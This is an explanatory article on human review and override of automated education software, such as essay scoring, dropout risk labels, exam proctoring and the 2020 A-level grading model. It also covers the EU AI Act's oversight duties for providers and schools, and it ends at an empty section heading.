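# Human override and user autonomy in automated decision software for education

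## How automated recommendations reach students and who can change them

Schools and universities use software to mark essays, sort applications, identify pupils who may drop out, monitor exams and suggest what a student should study next. Much of this software produces a *recommendation*, which is an output that a person considers when making a decision, such as a proposed grade, a risk flag or a suggested course. The *reviewer* is the person whose job is to check the recommendation and who can change the result, usually a teacher, tutor or administrator. An *override* occurs when the reviewer rejects, changes or reverses a recommendation.

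Some recommendations inform *high-risk decisions*, which can change a person's education, livelihood or rights. In EU law, the label covers decisions made or shaped by a system that serves a purpose listed in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act also distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and places it on the market, from the *deployer*, such as a school, which uses it. The provider usually designs the screen that displays the recommendations, while the deployer decides who reviews them and how much time they have.

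### The main kinds of software

*Automated marking* software scores written work. Texas uses it for STAAR, its state school tests. Computers score roughly three-quarters of the written answers, The Dallas Morning News reported in *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). High school students must pass the end-of-course tests to graduate, according to Dey (2026), though the state is phasing STAAR out. Tests like these are *summative assessment*, which counts towards a grade or qualification, whereas *formative assessment* serves only to help the student learn.

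*Admission* software reads applications. At Virginia Tech, a US public university, a staff member and an AI model each score an applicant's essay. According to the university's *FAQs* (2025), a second person reads the essay only if the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, and staff make every final decision. The model still has some influence, because no second person reads the essay if the model's score is within two points of the first reader's. *Placement* software assigns students to a course or level. A test score can also determine placement. In Texas, a student who fails the English test may have to take a remedial class.

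*Exam monitoring software* records students by webcam. Respondus, which sells one such product, lists events such as a face missing from the frame and gives each recording a low, medium or high "review priority". It warns instructors that "Flags aren't cheating". Instructors also choose a sensitivity level, and the strict setting adds a flag for a partly hidden face, so the same recording can look more suspicious under one setting than another. Universities give reviewers different duties. The University of Michigan's *Respondus Monitor Review Procedure* requires staff to check every high-priority student and enter "Violation" in the notes if they find one. Southern Illinois University Edwardsville's *Blackboard Ultra (Faculty)* guide asks instructors to watch the videos and judge for themselves, and suggests that even a low-risk recording may deserve a quick look.

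*Dropout early warning systems* estimate which pupils may not finish school on time. Wisconsin ran one for its public middle schools for about a decade.

*Adaptive tutoring* software chooses the next exercise, hint or explanation based on a student's earlier answers. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors as they reviewed a related conversational tool, an AI learning assistant that 159 statistics students used for weekly exercises. Adaptive software is also used in exams. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an AI examiner at Bar-Ilan University in Israel that questions programming students about their own code. It rates each answer from 1 to 5, then asks a harder question after a rating of 4 or more and an easier one after a rating of 2.5 or less.

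*Course recommendation* software ranks modules for a student, typically by comparing their record with those of earlier students. Someone who did well in statistics might find econometrics at the top of the list. The student may act on the list before anyone else has looked at it.

### The path of one essay score

Essay scoring on the Texas English test shows how student data becomes a final result. People have their widest influence before the test, because whoever sets the rubric and approves the scoring engine affects every later score, though without considering any particular student. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), educators agree on sample answers for each score, and the agency trains the engine on trial answers that human scorers have already marked. The engine must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one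 another.

When the student submits the essay, the engine produces a score and a confidence value, which indicates how well the score is likely to match a human's. It also marks answers that are blank, very short, apparently off-topic or full of words that weren't in its training material. The agency sends these answers, and those with low confidence values, to trained human scorers. Humans read at least a quarter of all answers, and their score becomes the official one. Otherwise the engine's score stands, possibly without anyone having read the essay. Staff compare human and machine results every day, which can expose a general fault in the engine but is a poor way to find one badly scored essay.

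The district receives a report with each student's total points, scale score and performance level. The agency's list of the report's contents does not include the confidence value or whether a person or the engine gave the score. The Dallas Morning News found that seven students at one Dallas high school who had failed the English test passed after a human rescored it. Some of them avoided remedial English, and one could stay in a class period with the basketball team.

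That correction came through an appeal, the last point at which a person can intervene. Parents or districts can request a human rescore, which cannot lower the score, and they pay $50 if the score stays the same. In 2025 the Dallas district submitted 5,420 tests, and 35% came back with higher scores. Statewide, roughly 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests had been submitted by then, and 28% of those submitted had changed scores. Neither percentage is the engine's error rate, since districts tend to submit tests whose scores they expect to rise. A Texas court also pointed out that a rescore can show that the human and machine scores differ, but not which is right.

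The school's principal also doubted that parents there, most of them on low incomes, would risk the $50 fee for a second opinion. Since December 2025 the state has automatically rescored long essays when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency (2026). For students further from the next level, someone still has to request a rescore, even if the essay was badly underscored.

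### A teacher and a counsellor

In a classroom, the person reviewing an automated recommendation usually knows the student. For example, a marking program might propose a grade for each of thirty essays. The teacher can open each essay and accept the grade or type another, and no grade enters the school's records until the teacher confirms it. The teacher knows things that the program has no data on, such as which skill the class has spent the month practising, but may have little time to review each of the thirty essays.

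A school counsellor who reads dropout flags has a less settled job. In Wisconsin, the state calculated a score from 0 to 100 for each pupil, using attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results, together with the pupil's school and demographic attributes. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page defines a score of 60 to mean that 60% of similar pupils in earlier years had graduated on schedule. Each score came with a margin of error, and the risk category depended on both:

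- high risk, if the score plus the margin was below 78.5
- low risk, if the score minus the margin was above 78.5
- moderate risk, if the range between those two values included 78.5

A pupil with a score of 70 and a margin of 5 was high risk, while a pupil with the same score and a margin of 10 was moderate risk. Schools saw the category as a red, yellow or green label beside the pupil's name. The Markup (2023) reported that many teachers and administrators did not know that race and eligibility for free or reduced-price school lunches affected the category.

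Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) report in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* that counsellors used the risk labels mainly to decide which pupils entering ninth grade to look at first. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, against 70% of those labelled high-risk (red). Some of the high-risk pupils who graduated on time may have done so because a school helped them. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction compared the red label to a car's "check engine" light, a reason to take a closer look.

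The state recommended that schools start with the high-risk group but did not require it, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically collected data on how schools responded to the risk labels. Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of a high-risk label by comparing pupils just above and just below the cutoff between risk categories. The label may have raised the chance of on-time graduation by 5%, but the plausible range ran from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. The state withdrew the dashboard in October 2023.

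Either the teacher or the counsellor can trust a recommendation too much or too little. Researchers have a name for each failure and for one way of testing for them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance | Accepting recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong | The teacher keeps 28 sound grades and changes two bad ones |
| Automation complacency | Checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants | The teacher confirms the last ten grades without opening the essays |
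| Automation bias | Giving automated advice more weight than other available evidence justifies | The counsellor trusts a green label over a colleague's report of trouble at home |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the system did not flag it | The counsellor overlooks a pupil with a green label who has stopped attending |
| Commission error | Acting wrongly because the system recommended it | The teacher fails a good essay because the program proposed a fail |
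| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement | The counsellor ignores the labels and picks pupils less accurately by instinct |
| Seeded error | A recommendation that testers make wrong on purpose, to see whether reviewers catch it | The school attaches a failing grade to a strong essay |

### Approving a decision and correcting it from outside

The teacher must act before a grade can count, whereas in the Bar-Ilan course the AI system issued grades by itself and teaching assistants stepped in when a student appealed. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its taxonomy of human roles on this difference. A person is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is *on the loop* if the process runs to a decision by default but the person can prevent, change or override the result.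 The paper compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

*Human oversight* is the arrangement of people, powers, time and tools through which an institution watches and corrects a system. Override is one part of it. According to Baum and Laux, an overseer always has a corrective role, but must also be systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially.

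Routine approval fails that test. Suppose the teacher clicks "confirm" on every proposed grade without reading the essays. Each grade depends on the click, but the teacher corrects nothing, so the student receives whatever the program proposed, right or wrong. Faas and colleagues, who adopt the same taxonomy, write that a gate people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all".

Other writers use the loop terms to rank how strict oversight is. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend a person in the loop for medium and high risks and a person on the loop for low ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also ranks approval of each decision as the strongest form of control, but adds that it turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Baum and Laux reject the ranking because a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than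 a perfunctory approver. Their argument is conceptual and does not establish how often either arrangement works.

On this view, approving grades does not in itself count as oversight, yet a teacher who reads every essay closely and blocks the bad grades is surely overseeing the program. Baum and Laux answer that one person can be both approver and overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats "user" and "overseer" as roles that the same person can fill. However, a teacher who works through the program all day may lose the distance needed to judge it. One remedy is a second layer of oversight, such as a head of department who looks for patterns across many confirmed grades.

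A person's role depends on which steps count as part of the process. Wisconsin's labels appeared on the screen without a counsellor's approval. But a label alone does not lead to a meeting, so a counsellor's approval may well be needed before a pupil is offered help.

The effect of human intervention also depends on when it happens. Baum and Laux distinguish correction before a result takes effect from periodic review, which improves later results, and from limits that people set in advance. The statistics tutors did periodic review, reading conversations after students had received the answers. Appeals fit this scheme less neatly because they reverse an individual result after it has taken effect. At Bar-Ilan, Sarne and colleagues counted 23 appeals among 247 students over three exercises, and staff upheld 16 of them at least in part. Thirteen of the appeals arose because the system repeatedly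 deducted marks for a fault in a file that staff had supplied. This error affected 148 code reviews, and staff raised the code score of every affected student, most of whom had never appealed.

### The teacher's judgement and the student's control

Software can reduce the autonomy of both teachers and students. Teachers use their professional judgement to decide what good work looks like and what a particular student needs. *Learner autonomy* means a student's informed and effective control over goals, tasks, help and data in learning software.

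*Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2025 research workshop, discusses risks to both teachers and students. Tutoring systems can help students and still weaken the teacher's role if their designers leave teachers out. Students may lose ownership of their learning when they hand over planning it and checking their own understanding. The workshop drew these concerns from earlier research and discussion, and the report does not measure how common either problem is.

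Protecting a teacher's autonomy does not necessarily protect a student's, or vice versa. When a teacher replaces a program's exercise with another, the teacher uses professional judgement, but the student has no more say than before. In the Bar-Ilan examination, no teacher took part in the questioning, but a student could ask for a different question once per examination and could later ask to retake the whole examination.

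## Why a person must be able to overrule a high-risk decision

Letting a reviewer overrule software can make decisions more accurate, because software makes mistakes on unusual cases and a reviewer may know something the data leave out. There are also reasons that concern how an institution treats people. Someone should be accountable for the result, the person affected should get a hearing and an explanation, and an institution loses public trust if nobody in it can correct an obvious mistake. England's 2020 A-level grades are relevant to all of these reasons.

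### The A-level grades of 2020

Students in England usually take A-levels at 18, and universities use the results to choose applicants. In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic and directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to arrange replacement grades that followed a similar pattern to earlier years. The Independent's *'Worst-case scenario'* (2020) reports that Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told MPs the regulator had first advised holding socially distanced exams.

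For every student in every subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought the student would most likely have achieved. They also ranked the students taking each subject. Ofqual wanted rankings because people compare students more reliably than they predict grades (*Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, 2020). Teachers graded 37.7% of entries at A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so using these grades unchanged would have disadvantaged students at stricter schools.

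Ofqual therefore had the exam boards apply a statistical model, which set the number of each grade that a school would receive in a subject. For most A-level entries, it worked as follows:

1. Take the school's results in the subject over the previous three years.
2. Use students' results at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, to predict how the earlier students and the 2020 students would each have done at a school that followed the national pattern.
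3. Adjust the school's past results by the difference between the two predictions, making a smaller adjustment if GCSE records are missing for some students.
4. Give out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
5. Move the grade boundaries nationally to bring each subject's overall results close to a national prediction.

The third step uses the formula P = c + r(q − p). P is the predicted share of students at a given grade or above, and c is the school's past share. The predictions for the earlier and current students are p and q, and r is the proportion of students with GCSE records in the earlier or current group, whichever is lower. In Ofqual's example of a school with 35 current students, 42.7% of past students had achieved a B or above. The predictions were 38.3% for the earlier students and 43.7% for the current ones, and r was 0.89, so the new figure was 47.5%.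 This meant 17 students could get a B or above. The student ranked 18th would get a C, before any national adjustment, even if the teacher had proposed an A.

Ofqual treated small classes differently because it judged that no statistical model could reliably predict their grades. It averaged each school's entries in 2020 and in the earlier data, using a type of average that stays low if either number is small. If the average was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model alone determined how many of each grade the school received. In between, Ofqual blended the teachers' grades with the model's results, giving them equal weight at an average of 10.

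This rule had a good statistical basis, but it let students in small classes keep grades that were often generous. About 72% of schools entering students for Latin were in the smallest class-size category, compared with 9% for mathematics. The share of A-level entries awarded the top two grades, A and A*, rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual linked the higher results in some subjects to small classes, but said results at different types of school also diverge in a typical year. Ofqual's *Annex Q* adds that the gaps between teachers' grades and final grades were similar across socio-economic groups overall, but larger for better-off students at A and A*.

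Students received their results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 grades that teachers proposed, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but roughly 25,000 were by two or more.

Teachers could not change a calculated grade before its release. Ofqual knew that the model might misgrade students who were unlike others at their school, and looked for a way to identify them. Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, published that December, describes a class of 20 in which the top-ranked student had much better GCSE results than the others. The teachers had proposed an A* for this student, and their grades for the class as a whole were almost exactly in line with the model's. The model gave the student an A, which Ofqual thought was potentially unfair. In another class, of 37, the model reduced the top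 student's grade from A* to C. The teachers' grades for that class were, on average, more than one grade higher than the model's, so some reduction seemed right, but Ofqual could not say how much.

Ofqual's filters picked out 0.3% or 0.4% of entries, depending on the method, but Ofqual had little confidence that these were the right ones. It decided against an automatic correction and left unusual students to appeal with evidence from their schools after the results came out. *Getting the grades they've earned*, published by the House of Commons Education Committee in July 2020, had already examined the appeal arrangements. The committee warned that not all students would be able to use the process for appealing over discrimination, according to The Sunday Post's *Students risk missing out on deserved exam results this summer, MPs warn*.

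The appeals went largely untested because, four days after results day, the government announced that students would receive their teachers' grades, according to UK Parliament's *Ofqual questioned on summer exam results* (2020). Exam boards reissued the results, and students kept the grade the model had calculated if it was higher. Ofqual never used the appeal process it had planned for unusual students. The reversal helped students whom the model had graded too low, but nobody examined their cases individually, and students with overgenerous teachers benefited too. The share of entries at A or above rose from 27.6% to more than 37%.

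### Unusual cases and missing facts

A model can be accurate for a group but wrong about one of its members. The A-level model assumed that a school's results would resemble its earlier ones, after adjustment for differences in GCSE performance. That was reasonable for most schools, but it worked against an exceptional student at a school that had rarely or never produced an A*.

However, an override only helps if the reviewer can tell which students are exceptional. Ofqual compared two imaginary students with the same GCSE results, the same rank and the same proposed grade of A*. One would have achieved the A* in an exam, while the other's teacher had been optimistic in proposing it. A reviewer with only the model's data could not tell them apart, but someone who had read their essays might. A school therefore needs to give its reviewer the student's work as well as the program's output.

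The reviewer may also know about a recent change. Ofqual told schools that the model ignored whether a school's results had been rising or falling, because for most schools such trends were too unstable to predict the next year's results. This rule was sensible for the country as a whole, but a head teacher might know that an excellent physics teacher had joined two years earlier and that the old results were a poor guide to the current class.

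Teachers have useful knowledge of their students, but they also want those students to do well, which may bias their judgment. A school can address this by asking reviewers to name the fact that justifies an override and show the evidence for it. A second person can then check whether a student's coursework supports an A, whereas a general feeling that the student deserves one is much harder to check.

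### The case for trusting the formula

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument against relying on expert judgement in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed some twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on matters such as success in training and reoffending. The rules did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. A later analysis of 136 studies by William Grove and colleagues (2000) found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and that experts were clearly better in only a small minority.

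Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, found the same pattern in university admissions. A simple formula using test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the applicant's previous college predicted graduate students' performance better than the admissions committee had. Dawes also showed that a formula can beat expert judgement without ideal weights. Even equal weights often work, partly because a formula always treats the same information the same way, while people vary from case to case.

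Teachers' and examiners' judgments vary too. In data on 60,824 A-level results that Ofqual reproduced from an earlier study, teachers' estimates matched the final grade only about half the time. About 36% were too high and 15% too low. Examiners also disagree about the same script. When Ofqual tested the A-level model on 2019 data, the model predicted a student's exact grade about as often as an ordinary examiner's marking would lead to the same grade as a senior examiner's. The test assumed that the teachers' rankings were correct, so it probably overstated the model's accuracy.

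Green (2021) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that institutions often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it. This is awkward because judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one.

Meehl himself suggested the best-known reply. If a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, but we learn that the professor has just broken a leg, we should ignore the formula, because this fact is reliable, clearly relevant and missing from its data. Meehl and Dawes accepted such exceptions but warned that experts find them too often. Their evidence therefore supports occasional overrides for specific reasons, but gives little support to a reviewer who adjusts grades by instinct.

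Consistency can also do harm when the rule is wrong. A faulty program can repeat the same mistake for every student, as the Bar-Ilan examiner did in 148 code reviews, whereas the mistakes of tired human examiners are scattered. Most of these studies also compare predictions with an outcome that people can later observe, such as whether a student graduated. But the "right" grade for an essay depends on what expert readers think good writing is, so a program cannot outperform all of them.

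### When an override raises accuracy

Three numbers determine whether a reviewer improves the results overall: the share of the software's recommendations that are correct (*a*), the share of its errors that the reviewer catches (*h*), and the share of its correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overturns (*f*). This assumes that the reviewer always replaces a caught error with the right answer.

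After the review, the correct results are the correct recommendations that the reviewer left alone, a(1 − f), plus the errors that the reviewer fixed, (1 − a)h:

accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

Without a review, accuracy is simply *a*. The review therefore helps only if it fixes more results than it spoils, which means that (1 − a)h must be greater than af. Rearranging gives:

h/f > a/(1 − a)

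Suppose a program proposes 1,000 grades and 50 are wrong, so that *a* is 0.95. The reviewer catches 20 of the 50 errors (40%) and overturns 19 of the 950 correct grades (2%). The number of correct grades rises from 950 to 951. The ratio h/f is 20, only just above the 19 that the condition requires. If the reviewer overturned 3% of the correct grades instead, the school would lose eight or nine correct grades overall.

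The better the software, the more careful the reviewer has to be:

| Share of recommendations that are correct | h/f must be greater than | Most correct grades a reviewer can overturn without lowering accuracy, if they catch 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 17.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

This is a reason to send people the doubtful grades first, as Texas does. If only 70% of the doubtful grades were correct, a reviewer who caught 40% of the errors and overturned 10% of the correct grades would improve accuracy. The same reviewer would reduce accuracy on a full set of grades that was 95% correct. However, under this approach nobody checks the wrong grades that the program rates as high-confidence.

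It is optimistic to assume that reviewers fix every error they catch. If the reviewer in the example replaced two of the 20 wrong grades with other wrong grades, the gain of one would become a loss of one. The condition also assumes that all errors are equally serious, and a school may disagree. If leaving an error in place does twice as much harm as introducing a new one, the ratio a reviewer must exceed falls from 19 to 9.5.

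Nobody can do this calculation for the 2020 A-levels because the students never sat the exams, so there are no true grades to compare the model's or the teachers' grades with. A school that uses marking software can estimate all three numbers if experts carefully regrade a sample of essays.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

If a school calculates that its reviewers fix exactly as many grades as they spoil, the arguments from unusual cases and missing facts would give it no reason to continue the same reviews, though it might improve them. The other reasons for override would still apply.

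One reason is that somebody should answer for the result. A student who asks why an essay failed should be able to reach a person who can look at the essay and either defend the grade or change it. An official without this power can answer for the general policy but can do little about the essay. It is unfair, though, to hold reviewers responsible for results they have no power to change. Viberg and colleagues draw on earlier work by other researchers for one condition of meaningful oversight, that people's responsibilities should match their actual capacity for control. Green describes what can happen when they don't match. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, and both the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, who had done poor work but had not chosen the system. The chief had admitted that the system was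 wrong 96% of the time.

Another reason is that people are owed a hearing and an explanation when a decision may harm them. Among the scholars Green cites, Reuben Binns argues that treating people as individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context. Danielle Citron objects that people often receive no notice of automated decisions and have no real chance to challenge them. Aziz Huq, however, doubts that everyone should have a general right to a human decision. These positions are compatible if software can make the initial decision and a person must hear the objection. A hearing is pointless unless the person conducting it can change the result. The explanation should also concern the student. Some A-level students could truthfully have been told "Your school has rarely had an A*", but that explanation had nothing to do with their own work.

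Of the reasons for human override, the A-level case best illustrates legitimacy, the public's acceptance that an institution has the right to decide. Before the results, Ofqual had assured schools in its *Letter to heads of centre* that the model gave "the fairest and most accurate results possible". Dickens (2020) reported in Schools Week that Taylor later said it had been a "fundamental mistake" to believe that the public would ever accept the grades. Large gaps between expected and final grades are common even in ordinary years. In the earlier study that Ofqual reproduced, 8.8% of results were two or more grades away from the teacher's estimate. Ofqual concluded that people accept such results because they come from work the student has done. In 2020 students had no exam performance to point to, and nobody could correct a grade before it came out.

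A school that cannot correct an obvious mistake gives people a good reason to distrust it, however accurate its software is on average. Public reaction does not prove whether a system is fair, though. People might trust a bad program because a friendly teacher signs off its grades.

Human review can also introduce errors, because reviewers make mistakes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) suggests that the Act may reflect a choice to protect human autonomy even if this leads to some human error. The paper also points out that overturning correct results can violate the rights of the people affected. In a school, these would be students whose correct grades a reviewer had changed. Accountability and a fair hearing therefore support a power to correct a grade when there is an objection or new evidence, but they do not justify asking teachers to second-guess every grade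 if doing so makes the results worse.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

Green argues that a promise of human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. All of them assumed that people can reliably correct algorithms, which Green concluded most research contradicts. In several parts of the United States, for instance, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial and detained them instead. Judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

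Green argues that these policies then help governments justify using bad tools. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than its staff, and answer complaints by saying that staff make the final decision. Austria's public employment service described its algorithm as objective and precise, but also called it only a "second opinion". Green says that officials who think a tool needs frequent overrides to be safe should improve it or stop using it.

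Green also sees a contradiction in asking for both consistent rules and human discretion. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it can never change a decision. This is a fair criticism of the court's reasoning, but it does not apply to every kind of review. A teacher can give a proposed grade some weight and still reject it after finding that the program misread a quotation.

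Green also cites evidence that human override can work. In an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors when deciding which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Most of his other evidence comes from courts, policing and experiments. Teachers may do better because they often know the student and can read the work, or worse because they have thirty essays to check in an evening. Settling this will require studies of teachers and tutors, and Green leaves open how much better-designed oversight could help.

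He does not propose leaving decisions to software either. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and show that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. Ofqual did part of this in 2020. It tested several models and checked their effects on different groups of students, but it published its full technical account on results day, too late for anyone to act on it.

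Under Green's proposal, override could no longer be an excuse for buying poor software, but it would still be necessary because even a program that passes public review will misjudge some students. A school that followed his advice and tested its marking program and reviewers before using them would still need a teacher who could change a grade when a student showed that the program had ignored the second page of an essay.

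## What the law requires of education software and its users

From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk education software to build it so that a person can overrule it, and will require schools that use it to assign people who are able to do so. An amendment in 2026 set that date. Data protection law already limits the decisions that software can make alone, and the UK, some US states and individual universities have their own rules.

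### What the software must let a reviewer do

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of July 2026. The article also lists five things that providers must enable those people to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to monitor it for faults and unexpected results. A teacher might need to know that a marking program is unreliable on very short answers. The teacher would also need a way to notice if the program began failing twice as many essays as it did last term.

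They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. The article mentions in particular systems that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions, as most marking, admission and placement software does.

Users must be able to interpret the software's output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. Wisconsin's dropout labels show how difficult this can be. A counsellor who took "moderate" to mean that a pupil was doing better than one labelled "high" could be mistaken, because the label might only mean that the estimate was less certain.

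The people overseeing the system must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A teacher therefore doesn't have to show that a marking program is generally faulty before rejecting one of its grades. The word "reverse" also suggests that this power continues after a result has taken effect. A program that permanently locked each grade once the teacher clicked "confirm" would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

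Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, through a stop button or something similar. The article covers many kinds of machine and does not explain what a safe state is in a school. In a monitored exam, it would presumably mean that the software stops flagging students and students carry on writing. For a marking program, it might mean withholding every grade that students have not yet seen.

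The provider can build these safeguards into the product, identify measures for the school to carry out, or do both. For example, it could display each essay beside its proposed grade and instruct schools to have a second teacher read any essay that would fail. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output, so a system that released most grades by itself, as the Texas essay engine does, might comply if its oversight measures matched the risk.

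### What the school must do

A school that uses a high-risk system is a deployer, and Article 26 sets out its main duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the school must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

These words rule out some common arrangements. A teaching assistant who can report a doubtful grade but cannot change it lacks authority. A teacher who has never learned what a program's confidence value means lacks training. "Support" is vaguer. A teacher with thirty essays to check in an evening could argue that it includes enough time to read them, but the article sets no minimum time or maximum caseload.

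Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a listed system makes or assists decisions about them. The logs can show whether a reviewer ever opened the work. The Act separately gives some people a right to an explanation.

Before deploying a system, some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess how their use of it could affect people's fundamental rights. They must update the assessment when circumstances change and notify the authority that supervises the market. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for this assessment and invited comments until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. A public university could use the assessment to record who will review proposed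 grades and how much time they will have.

### Why the duties start in December 2027

The rules for listed uses such as education were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027. One reason was a lack of harmonised standards, the technical documents that turn the Act's general requirements into detailed ones. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers.

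The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that by late that month they had published one standard, on how providers manage quality, and were still developing the rest. A company designing a review screen therefore has the wording of Article 14 to follow, but so far no harmonised standard on human oversight.

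Older products may have longer to comply. As first adopted, the Act exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the rules took effect, unless their design later changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 even if their design had not changed.

### Which education software is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including four in education (point 3). The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page explains that these systems may determine the course of a person's education and career, and so affect their ability to earn a living. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of software that falls inside and outside each of the four uses.

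| Listed use | Example inside the category | Example outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding admission, or assigning people to institutions or programmes | Software that evaluates applications, transcripts and test scores | A chatbot that answers general questions about entry requirements |
| Evaluating learning outcomes | Software that proposes grades for quizzes that count towards a final result | A pronunciation tool whose feedback only the student uses |
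| Assessing the level of education a person should receive or can access | A placement tool that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class to staff | A tool that suggests courses to students from the interests they enter |
| Monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests | Software that analyses faces and keystrokes during an online exam | A plagiarism check on homework |

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Companies and others could comment until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, by the software company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Even the final guidelines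 will not bind the courts, and will mainly indicate how the authorities are likely to read the Act.

The Commission classifies marking software as high-risk when it is used for summative assessment, which includes determining a final grade or proposing intermediate grades that count towards it. Software used only for formative assessment, to help a student learn, is not high-risk. The Commission puts most adaptive tutoring in the formative group, including programs that adjust the difficulty of exercises and platforms that show teachers how engaged their students are.

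The same product can become high-risk if a teacher uses its output differently. One of the Commission's examples is a learning assistant that gives students formative feedback and produces a report with grades at the end of each unit. The Commission treats it as high-risk because the teacher also consults the reports when deciding end-of-term grades. The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a provider that wants to avoid the high-risk category has a reason to state that teachers should not use its reports for grading. A school that ignores this statement may take on new legal duties.

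The Commission's reading of the Act is open to challenge. Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process" (quoted in Media and Learning, 2026). An adaptive tutor steers the learning process when it gives an easier exercise to a student who has failed one. The Commission says "evaluate learning outcomes" refers to summative assessment, which can steer a student's education through the grade it produces. This reading keeps thousands of ordinary practice exercises out of the high-risk category, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, could give the words their apparent, broader meaning.

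The draft also leaves it unclear whether dropout warnings like Wisconsin's are high-risk, since none of its education examples is one. The list in Annex III is exhaustive, so software that labels pupils as at risk of dropping out would be high-risk only if its intended purpose matched a listed use, such as deciding which level of class a pupil could enter. A label that only prompted a counsellor to talk to the pupil might fall outside the list, even though it could affect how staff treated that pupil for years.

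The legal status of course recommendation tools is also uncertain. The Commission excludes a tool that students use to explore courses based on interests and career goals they supply themselves. A university tool that ranks modules by comparing a student's grades with those of earlier students works differently. If staff also used the ranking to decide who was ready for an advanced module, the tool would resemble much more closely the placement tools that the Commission includes.

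Some software is illegal whatever its safeguards. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An exam monitor that tried to detect nervousness as a sign of cheating would be illegal even if a teacher checked its flags.

### Exemptions, profiling and human involvement

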